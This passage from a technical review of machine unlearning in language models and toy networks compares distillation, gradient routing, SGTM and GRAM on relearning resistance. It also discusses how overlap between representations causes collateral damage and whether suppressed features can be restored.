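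The failures of existing methods make this argument plausible but don't prove that no low-compute method exists. An experiment on copying an oracle tests the central claim more directly.

### Same outputs, different starting weights

Most unlearning methods aim, at best, to match an oracle's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that models matched to an oracle still relearned quickly, and they also tested whether the starting weights were the cause.

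The experiment had two settings. In the language setting, a model with 100 million parameters learned from a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and Korean was the knowledge to be removed. The oracle had the same design but learned only from English. In the arithmetic setting, the models had about 300 million parameters. The original model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

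The researchers then trained two students to copy each oracle. One student started with the weights of the model that had learned everything, and the other started with random weights. Both trained on all the material, including the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems. At each position in the text, the loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ q log(q / p)

where q is the oracle's probability for a token, p is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the oracle gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37.

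It fell close to zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then trained the students and the oracle on the forget material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the Korean setting and 2 million in the arithmetic setting. At all ten step sizes they tried, the student that started with random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle, and the student that started with the original weights relearned much faster.

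The two students had the same design, teacher and training material, and their outputs were nearly the same, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. A better objective for the outputs would not have helped, because the first student had already met the ideal one almost perfectly.

This is strong evidence against methods that train only on outputs, but weaker evidence against methods that edit activations or weights directly, some of which have become harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a technique called MCU to RMU and other methods. On WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, models with MCU recovered less accuracy after relearning than those without it, and their MMLU scores were about as good or better. MCU starts from the network's original weights, so this result counts against the strongest form of the third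 view. However, to show removal, a model would have to relearn as slowly as an oracle, which is a much harder test than recovering less than RMU.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer with an oracle would simply use the oracle. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a substitute, called Unlearn-and-Distill, that doesn't need one:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token about the same probability on forget texts.
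2. Create a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new network to copy the unlearned model's outputs on the original pretraining data.

The new network receives Korean text in the third step, but its teacher's predictions for that text contain little useful information about Korean. The researchers needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data to carry out the first step, whereas filtering would have required labels for all of it.

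Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods, and in some cases the new network was nearly as slow to relearn as one trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic setting, where the teacher still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right and only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3 and 80 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher balances forgetting and retaining poorly.

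This process doesn't require identifying any features. The new network develops its own directions and presumably stores them in superposition, as its teacher did. It never learns much Korean, so Korean doesn't have to be separated from English and deleted.

Distillation can make forgetting last longer, but it offers no obvious way to make it more selective. If unlearning biology has also damaged the teacher's knowledge of medicine, a student that copies the teacher faithfully will copy that damage too. The teacher's outputs therefore still have to separate the two subjects.

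### Damaging only part of the network

In these experiments, the new network needed as many training steps as the original model had needed. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random weights of the kind used to start a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old network is lost, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, the copy becomes a new random network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its old value and gains noise at 6 per cent of the usual starting size.

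The damaged copy then learns from the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once. Larger values of α slowed relearning and increased the compute needed for repair. In the language setting, the relationship was roughly linear. The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone could also work.

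At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, but even this improved method needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computation of retraining. Protection increased with the amount of the old network that the researchers destroyed, which is evidence for the third view.

UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a model that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues had neither the original training data nor enough computing power for a long repair, so they distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent as many. The model recovered poorly when they damaged it more:

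| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6 the model scored no better than chance, so the researchers used α = 0.25 for their main tests on WMDP. UNDO made relearning harder in these tests too, but it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability.

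Lee and colleagues blame the short repair for this result. In the small models, a value of 0.6 had required about 35 per cent of the pretraining data for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma's pretraining data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. Their explanation is reasonable, but only a much larger experiment could confirm it. Developers may already budget for some of the cost of a longer repair, since companies often distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

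### Gradient routing

A developer who knows in advance what might need to be removed can instead train the network in sections, controlling which parts learn from which texts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this.

Gradient routing changes backpropagation by multiplying the slopes at chosen points by a mask, which can differ from one piece of text to the next. A mask value of 1 leaves a slope unchanged, and a value of 0 blocks it. The model still uses all its neurons to make the prediction, but training then adjusts the weights of only some of them.

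Confining what a model learns from one word to one part of the network can gather related knowledge there too. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined learning from the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not confined learning from those words. Raising the activation along that dimension made the model write about California.

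Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, routing some texts to a region creates features there that also help the model predict related texts that nobody has labelled. Because those predictions are already better, other parts of the network receive a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

In the smallest possible case, a model has two weights, a and b, and predicts a + b on biology texts, where the correct value is 1. Weight a is in a removable section, b is in the rest of the network, and both start at zero. Training reduces the squared error (1 − a − b)². Texts labelled as biology can change only a, while unlabelled biology texts change both weights equally.

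If half the biology texts have labels and the two kinds are evenly mixed, *a* grows twice as fast as *b*. Training ends with *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, so deleting *a* leaves a third of what the model learned. If 90 per cent have labels, *b* ends at 0.09. If all the labelled texts come first, *a* reaches 1 before any unlabelled text appears, so the error is zero and *b* never changes. A filter that discarded the labelled texts would do much worse, because *b* would eventually reach 1 from the unlabelled texts alone.

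Absorption also carries a risk. A region that attracts Oregon along with California could take useful knowledge with it when someone deletes it.

Cloud and colleagues tested deletion on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget set. They added neurons, routed selected words in the forget stories to them, and deleted those neurons after training. A little more training on the other stories repaired some of the damage. When some forget stories had no labels, the method removed more than data filtering did, even after further training on 64 forget stories. When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most durable method. Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep, and routing more text made it worse still.

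Deletion was less selective in a test on a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on bioweapons-related papers and by 1.94 on general web text. After brief training on web text and then on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the bioweapons-related papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The deletion had disrupted the whole model, but the damage that remained after training was concentrated on virology.

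### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small section of every transformer block for the target subject. In their Wikipedia model, the biology section contained 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block and one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

Training treats three groups of texts differently:

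| Text | Sections used for prediction | Sections that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Biology and general | Biology |
| Set aside as not biology | General | General |
| Unlabelled | Biology and general | Biology and general |

For texts labelled as biology, the program calculates all the gradients as usual, then discards those for the general section's weights. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which changed the gradients that other layers received and still let some general weights learn from the biology texts. For texts labelled as not biology, the program temporarily sets the biology section to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the developer sets the biology section to zero permanently.

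Shilov and colleagues first measured how much knowledge escapes into the general section. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The share that escaped fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

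They also looked for absorption in the gradients. Even without masks, Spanish text changed the Spanish section much more than English text did. But in the general section, the gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Gradient size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish escaped, and the researchers suggest that gradient direction matters too.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

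In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labelled the biology articles as biology and a random tenth of the other articles as not biology, and left the rest, including most of the medical articles, unlabelled.

After deletion, the model needed about 92 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained with the strict filter, which also removed related subjects, needed the same amount, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. SGTM therefore removed biology about as durably as leaving the articles out of training.

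Part of this resistance could have come from the model being weaker overall. To check, the researchers compared SGTM with filtered models whose training they stopped early so that all had similar losses on general subjects. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained without biology articles. SGTM's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that it had hidden some of the knowledge only superficially.

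The side effects are easiest to compare as a compute penalty, the share of an ordinary model's training that one could skip and still reach the same loss. A 99 per cent penalty on biology, for instance, means the model knows about as much biology as an ordinary model does after 1 per cent of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
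| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filter biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because the saved computation was used to train them on more general articles. Shilov and colleagues also report a general penalty of 6 per cent for SGTM.

A penalty of about 6 per cent is small for such durable forgetting, but the 38 per cent penalty on neighbouring subjects is not. SGTM kept much more knowledge of those subjects than the strict filter did, and much less than the weak one. Dividing the network made biology easy to delete, but knowledge of medicine still depended on it.

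The main version of SGTM was also a poor choice for a developer who wanted one model with biology and one without. Its biology penalty was 85 per cent before deletion, because the section for biology was too small to learn the subject well. With a larger section and looser masks, the penalty was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after.

### Tests on larger models

In the largest follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) went well beyond these sizes, training models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP block for every restricted subject. Texts on a subject always train its module but only sometimes train the shared part of the network. Removing the module later produces a model without knowledge of that subject, so a company could serve different versions to different customers.

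The researchers tested GRAM on four subjects in a model with 800 million parameters: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM matched separate models trained on filtered data in both what it kept and what it removed. It also resisted further training on about 500,000 tokens of a removed subject roughly as well as those models, while a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost. GRAM produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering would have required five runs.

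GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on the removed subjects, so a lower score means more forgetting. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. Much of an ordinary model's early progress on any subject is general skill with language, which a model can learn from other texts, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60 per cent of its knowledge of virology.

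GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both methods left larger models relatively further behind on the removed subjects. This weakens the objection that dividing a network works only in tiny models. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would blur the separation.

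With complete labels, gradient routing did about as well as a simpler method, which trains a model without any of the restricted subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights for each subject. The durable forgetting in these experiments therefore seems to come from keeping the knowledge in separate weights, and gradient routing is only one way to do that. Its advantages over the simpler method were that it coped better with missing labels and that several modules could run together without interfering.

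### When even filtered models relearn quickly

Keeping knowledge out of a network doesn't stop someone from adding it later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to suppress medical knowledge.

They then trained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At the largest size, the model trained only on filtered data needed 100,000 tokens. Applying RMU to that model raised the figure to 150,000. The model pretrained with suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

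This complicates the definition of removal as making knowledge about as hard to regain as to learn from scratch. The filtered model had to learn most of its medical knowledge from scratch, but it still caught up almost immediately. The model with suppression was harder to train on the material than a model that had missed it. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of that model's pretraining data, so a determined attacker could easily train on that many.

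These token counts are far below the 85 to 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, probably because the tests differ. The Wikipedia models had to match a model already trained on the same kind of biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi's benchmark model had been trained on educational web pages, so a little training on PubMed papers could make up for missing medical knowledge by teaching the style of those papers. Token counts are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but they don't show how much training it takes in general to relearn a subject.

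### Cost and choosing the target in advance

Distillation can begin after a developer discovers a problem, but it may require most of the computation of a new training run. Deletion takes almost no computation with gradient routing, but the developer has to choose the subjects before training starts. That might suit bioweapons or cyberattacks, which developers already know they may want to restrict, but it suits privacy requests much less well because nobody knows in advance who will ask for deletion.

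A network could instead reserve neurons for individual passages, as *Memorization Sinks* (2025) does for text that appears repeatedly in training and that the model might memorise. Each passage activates its own fixed selection of reserved neurons, and deleting the reserved neurons removes much of the memorised text. The training program must give a passage the same identifier every time it appears. The method isolated memorised text less effectively when the identifiers were wrong half the time.

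Lasting removal also does not protect against a user who supplies the missing information. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without biology knowledge could still use dangerous biological information in its prompt, as models trained on filtered data can. They recommend SGTM as one of several safeguards.

Dividing a network doesn't resolve overlap between the subjects themselves either. If biology and medicine share some knowledge, a developer must put it either in the removable section, where deleting it would harm medicine, or in the general section, where some biology would survive. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible in such cases with any method. The overlap that comes from training is easier to change. Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to train models that differed in how entangled biology was with everything else.

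## Whether overlap causes the damage to retained knowledge

Interpretability researchers have long assumed that unlearning damages other knowledge because that knowledge shares structure with the target. For one kind of linear edit, this follows from the projection formula, but training can sometimes avoid the damage despite an overlap, as it did in the toy network with two opposite features. Measuring how much overlap matters in a language model would require changing the overlap while keeping everything else the same. Wybitul and colleagues came closest to doing this.

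### Six models trained on the same articles

The researchers trained six models of the same design on the same Wikipedia articles. The models differed only in how much of their training used SGTM, which confines what a model learns from biology articles to a small section of the network. One was trained without it, one with it throughout, and the other four with it for only the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the steps. The researchers used SGTM only because it also separates biology from other subjects in the model's activations, so they didn't delete the biology section afterwards.

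To measure that separation, they took 1,024 test texts from each group of subjects, averaged each text's final-layer activations over its tokens and scaled the result to length 1. Each text then became a point and each group of subjects a cloud of points. Their first measure came from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*:

entanglement = (V_f + V_r) / (½(d_f² + d_r²))

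V_f and V_r are the average squared distances of the forget and retain points from their own cloud's centre. d_f and d_r are the distances from those centres to the centre of all the points. If two clouds of equal size have V_f = V_r = 1 and their centres are 2 apart, the score is 2. If the centres are 0.2 apart, it is 200.

The other two measures use more than the clouds' centres. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation, so it can detect a difference in shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random lines and measures how far one cloud's points would have to move to match the other's.

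Biology moved away from the other subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM rose, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues compared general subjects with biology's neighbours (medicine, chemistry and earth science), two groups that SGTM had treated alike. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

These measures compare sets of text representations, and two sets can move apart while many of the underlying feature directions still overlap. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* that there is no widely accepted way to measure superposition in a neural network. The experiment therefore tests entanglement in the broad sense and can't isolate superposition.

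### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent (WGA), weight divergence regularisation (WDR) and RMU. WGA is a version of gradient difference that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts badly. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values, and its objective has no forget term.

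They ran each method at four to six settings, five times each, and compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A model with that increase typically assigns the correct next token about two thirds of the probability it did before. The table shows how much greater the damage was in the most entangled model than in the most disentangled ones.

| Method | General subjects | Neighbouring subjects |
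|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error bars | Slightly more, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The WGA results are the most convincing. The models fell into two groups, with more damage at 40 per cent SGTM or less than at 60 per cent or more, and the entanglement measures also changed most between 40 and 60 per cent. With RMU, the model with 20 per cent SGTM was an exception, doing about as well as the most disentangled models.

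RMU's damage to general subjects was also around a hundred times smaller than WDR's, even in the most entangled model, so a fourfold reduction in it may not matter much in practice. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage to neighbouring subjects under RMU was too small for their experiment to rank the models.

### What else SGTM changed

The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. But SGTM changes more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also concentrates biology knowledge in a few neurons and attention heads, which might make that knowledge easier to remove regardless of entanglement.

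The models probably also knew different amounts of biology before deletion, since Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model was already weak in biology at that point. Wybitul and colleagues measured each rise in loss from the model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 might still represent different amounts of forgetting depending on how well the model knew biology. They also trained only one model at each level of SGTM.

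Even so, this is the best evidence so far that overlap causes part of the damage. It supports the premise of researchers who want to separate features first, although here training produced the separation and nobody identified any features. It also supports those who think behaviour can change without separation, because all three methods reached the same level of forgetting in the most entangled model, though with more damage to retained knowledge.

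For the third view, the experiment suggests that dividing a network during training can help even if the developer later uses an ordinary unlearning method. It doesn't show whether the forgetting would last, because it included no relearning tests.

### Harder and easier forget sets

Earlier studies kept the model fixed and changed what it had to forget. Zhao and colleagues had image classifiers forget sets of 3,000 training images. They ranked the training images by how far each one's representation in the network's last hidden layer was from the average, then took three sets from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,080 and 1,610.

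Every method tested did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that train on random wrong labels did especially badly, probably because training on a wrong label for one image also changes the predictions for similar images in the retain set. But the three sets contained different images, which may have differed in ways other than entanglement. Zhao and colleagues found, for example, that most methods have more difficulty unlearning images that a network has memorised.

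Damage also varies within a single model. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, show why with linear regression. Gradient ascent on one example x_f moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for another example x_q changes in proportion to the dot product x_q · x_f. On average, the squared error then grows in proportion to

(x_q · x_f)²

Damage grows with the square of the dot product, so an example with a dot product of 0.5 is damaged 25 times as much as one with 0.1. The squared overlap also determined the loss from a projection, although here the edit comes from training. When Dolgova and Stich made a classifier of handwritten digits forget the nines, the digits whose representations were most similar to those of nines lost the most accuracy compared with a retrained model.

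Language models show the same tendency. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10 per cent gap in answer probability between the retained facts most and least similar to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds a similar pattern, so it trains more often on retained examples close to the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) adds a second training stage to restore performance on the retained examples most strongly related to the target.

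Such repairs may not restore knowledge outside the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for a simplified classifier trained on random labels, further training on all the retained examples can restore correct predictions for those examples but still leave errors on new examples nearby.

### Filtering the overlap out of the update

Facts with similar activations in a model are usually also similar in meaning or wording, so these correlations can't show which kind of similarity causes the harm. Changing the unlearning method gives a more direct test. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, studied a small Llama model unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". By their measure, which compares the directions of weight updates, this also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly.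 For more distant facts, the figure was around 8 per cent.

The cause is visible in the formula for the update. For one token, the change to a grid of weights W is proportional to the product of two vectors:

change in W ∝ g aᵀ

Here a is the vector of activations entering the layer, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. On another text, with activations a′, the edit changes the layer's output by an amount proportional to g(a · a′). If both texts strongly activate a direction for "question about a capital city", the dot product is large and the edit affects both answers.

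CIR removes the most common directions from a and g before calculating the update. This treats whatever many of the training texts share as irrelevant to the particular fact. It makes the update more specific but leaves the model's activations entangled.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR, which filters out the shared directions, on cybersecurity questions from WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B. In one comparison, they used the same unlearning loss with and without CIR, allowed the same small rise in general loss, and then retrained the models on other facts from the same field. Accuracy afterwards was 57.2 per cent without CIR and 43.7 per cent with it.

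Their headline claim of 30 times less disruption is harder to interpret because it reflects the limits they set. They stopped CIR when general loss rose by 0.1 per cent and the older methods when it rose by 3 per cent. Under the 0.1 per cent limit, however, no older method lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The assumption behind CIR suits rare facts. Sondej and Yang expect CIR to work less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may be common to many texts.

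### Pushing representations apart

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, change the activations themselves. For each pair of a forget text and a retain text, they add a penalty proportional to

−log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ)

where s⁺ is the similarity between the forget text and a paraphrase of it, and s⁻ is its similarity to the retain text. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ sets how sharply the penalty responds. The penalty shrinks as forget texts cluster together and move away from retain texts.

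Adding the penalty to SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, lowered the entanglement score from 92.2 to 11.1 on a benchmark of news articles. The penalty also improved the overall balance of forgetting and retention in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark tested.

The extra training signal alone could explain the better scores, so Tang and Khanna also applied the penalty and the unlearning in separate steps. They first trained a model with the penalty and a retain loss but no forget loss, then removed the penalty and ran an ordinary unlearning method. Compared with ordinary unlearning for the same total number of passes through the data, this raised the overall score on TOFU from 0.734 to 0.771 for SimNPO and from 0.654 to 0.704 for NPO.

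This is good evidence that separation helps, but the first stage also reduced a measure of how easily the model could reproduce the forget texts from 0.890 to 0.434, so the second stage had less left to do. The model had also learned about the TOFU authors through recent fine-tuning, which may make the task unusually easy. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, points out that unlearning such facts always has a solution with no collateral damage, namely the model as it was before fine-tuning. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that removing knowledge from pretraining must cause some damage.

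Separation may matter more when removal requests accumulate. After four successive requests on the news benchmark, SimNPO had lost 37.1 per cent of its retained knowledge without the penalty and 3.0 per cent with it. But the model with the penalty also forgot less with each later request, so part of its advantage may come from weaker unlearning.

### Layers that multiply

The design of a network can also affect how much its tasks overlap. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, compared ordinary ReLU networks with bilinear ones, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs:

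(w · x)(v · x)

They trained both kinds to compute

y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three parts of the input and A and B are fixed grids of numbers. The networks then had to forget the first term and keep the second, although both use x₂.

In the bilinear network, each active neuron specialised in one term, because a bilinear neuron can multiply parts of x₁ and x₂ and ignore x₃. Most neurons in the ReLU network responded to x₁, x₂ and x₃. When the researchers deleted the neurons that contributed most to the first term, the bilinear network lost nearly all of that term and kept over 90 per cent of its performance on the second. The ReLU network lost both terms at about the same rate.

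The comparison favours bilinear networks because their neurons compute products and the task consists of products. Nema and colleagues don't claim that the result carries over to less structured tasks. They note that gated layers, which also multiply two sums, partly share this property. Llama models already use gated layers, yet unlearning Paris in one affected Madrid, so multiplication alone doesn't seem to solve the problem in language models.

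### Damage to entities nobody asked to remove

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that unlearning can damage knowledge of entities the removal request never named. A company that checks only the named person or product and a general test might miss this damage. The study examined requests to forget entities whose internal representations closely aligned with those of other entities. Across two models and three subject areas, scores on these other entities fell by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.052 for random requests of the same size.

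The damage was fairly specific, because scores on a separate group of entities fell by only 0.082. Li, Zhu and colleagues say that the affected entities need not be obviously related in meaning to those in the request. However, they matched the random requests for size but not for how thoroughly the model forgot the named entities, so stronger unlearning may explain part of the difference.

Extra training to separate the shared representations restored much of the lost knowledge, but in some cases it also restored knowledge that had been deliberately removed, since overlap can spread repair as well as damage.

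### Shared meaning or lack of room

Overlap can come from the subjects themselves or from packing many features into few dimensions. *MeGU* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of overlap between subjects, in which an image classifier has to forget dinosaurs but keep wolves, and the two classes share some visual features. An unlearning method should remove only what is unique to dinosaurs.

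Larger networks should pack facts less tightly, and this appears to be true. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) found overlaps between stored facts in every layer of every language model it examined, but they were fewer and weaker in larger models. Some overlaps persisted regardless of size. For example, the first layer of all four models represented Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky almost identically, perhaps because they share a first name.

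One might also look at which features occur together. Features that are never active at once can share space with little interference, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also notes. Overlap between them would therefore suggest packing, while overlap between features that often occur together would suggest shared meaning.

This test is unreliable because packing many features into few dimensions can also bring related features together. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in small networks. These clusters weakened when the hidden layer grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but reappeared when training penalised large weights. So a cluster that seems to reflect shared meaning may exist partly because the network had too few dimensions or was trained to keep its weights small.

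Similar wording can also cause overlap. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared a forget set with text that had similar sentence structure and with text on the same topic. The text with similar structure produced activations and weight updates much closer to those for the forget set. This could partly explain the link between Paris and Madrid, since the sentences about them have the same form.

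A measure based only on text could help separate these causes. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built networks of Harry Potter characters and of US senators, linking any two that appeared together. Entities with no such link but strongly overlapping activations would be good candidates for packing. Shah and colleagues instead used their measure to predict which facts survive unlearning. Better-connected facts were more likely to survive a method that trains the model on generic replacement answers, but less likely to survive gradient ascent.

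Even a perfect measure of overlap wouldn't predict the damage by itself. Wasilewski and colleagues trained toy networks with known features on a series of tasks and tracked which features faded. Weakly represented features with a lot of overlap were the most vulnerable, while strongly represented ones often survived despite similar overlap.

The experiment with six models can't separate the two causes either. The articles were the same for every model, so the overlap between subjects didn't change. The damage still fell, so at least some of it was avoidable. But SGTM may have separated unrelated features that shared space, or it may have given biology its own copy of features that medicine also uses, such as "this text mentions a virus". A cleaner test would train networks of different widths on two invented subjects with no facts, vocabulary or sentence forms in common. If unlearning one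 subject still damaged the other, and the damage shrank in wider networks, the likely cause would be unrelated features sharing space.

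## Whether a silent output means the fact is gone

Wybitul and colleagues counted a model as having forgotten biology once its loss on biology articles had risen by a set amount. That rise could mean that the model's knowledge of biology was gone or only hidden. Researchers can distinguish the two most reliably in small networks whose features they know. In language models they have to rely on probes and further training, and the results of both are easy to misread.

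### Restoring one number

In the toy networks with two opposite features, A and B, Samanta and colleagues silenced B's output by training only the readout. That output is

x̂_B = ReLU(s + b)

where s is a weighted sum of the hidden activations and b is the bias. Lowering b far enough makes s + b negative for almost every input, and the ReLU turns all of those sums into zero. But s may still be higher when B is present. In this made-up example, training has lowered b from 0 to −1:

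| Features present | s | Output with b = −1 | Output with b = 0 | Absolute value of s − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Restoring the old bias makes B detectable again. Because a bias adds the same amount to every sum, it can't change their order, so the repair works only if the difference was still present in s.

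Samanta and colleagues restored b to its old value, taken from a saved copy of each network, and changed nothing else. Across 100 networks, the average AUROC for B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With an alarm threshold chosen on separate inputs, the repaired output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B and gave false alarms on 1.09 per cent of the others. Recovery was partial, but similar networks had an AUROC of only 0.853 before suppression.

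The last column of the example shows why the false alarms matter. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes B's output larger too. The AUROC fell to 0.159, much worse than chance, because the output was higher for A alone than for B alone. A researcher who tested only inputs containing B would have mistaken this for recovery.

How well the repair worked also depended on the network's design. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the readout, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538; it had been 0.787 before suppression. Other networks used GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU that doesn't cut negative sums off completely. In these, the typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still ranked the inputs as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851 without any repair.

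### How the other outputs push a feature out

When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder as well, B's contribution to the hidden activations almost vanished, and restoring the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501). To test whether the penalty on B's output caused this, they took 30 suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained each for another 5,000 steps in three ways.

| Further training | Length of B's contribution | AUROC of a linear probe for B |
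|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Only the other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B removed from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| Only B's output | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs was enough to shrink B's contribution by nearly 99 per cent, even with no loss on B's own output. The cause is interference. Let a be the error in some other output when B has its average strength, and let ξ be the difference between B's actual and average strength. If B's contribution has length v and the output picks it up with weight c, the average squared error is the average of

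(a + cvξ)² = a² + 2acvξ + c²v²ξ²

When B is independent of the other features, the middle term averages zero, because ξ offsets errors as much as it adds to them on average. The last term averages c²v²σ², where σ² is the variance of B's strength. This average grows with the size of v, so gradient descent shrinks v. The slope is proportional to v, so the decline is roughly exponential.

Samanta and colleagues prove a version of this for many outputs at once. The theorem requires that B be independent of the retained features and that, with the rest of the network held fixed while v changes, B's effect on the retained outputs be proportional to ξ. A ReLU can break the proportionality, since B may switch a neuron on or off, and in real training the rest of the network changes along with v. The theorem is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation of the experiment. Any part of B's contribution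 that affects no retained output adds nothing to the loss, so it remains.

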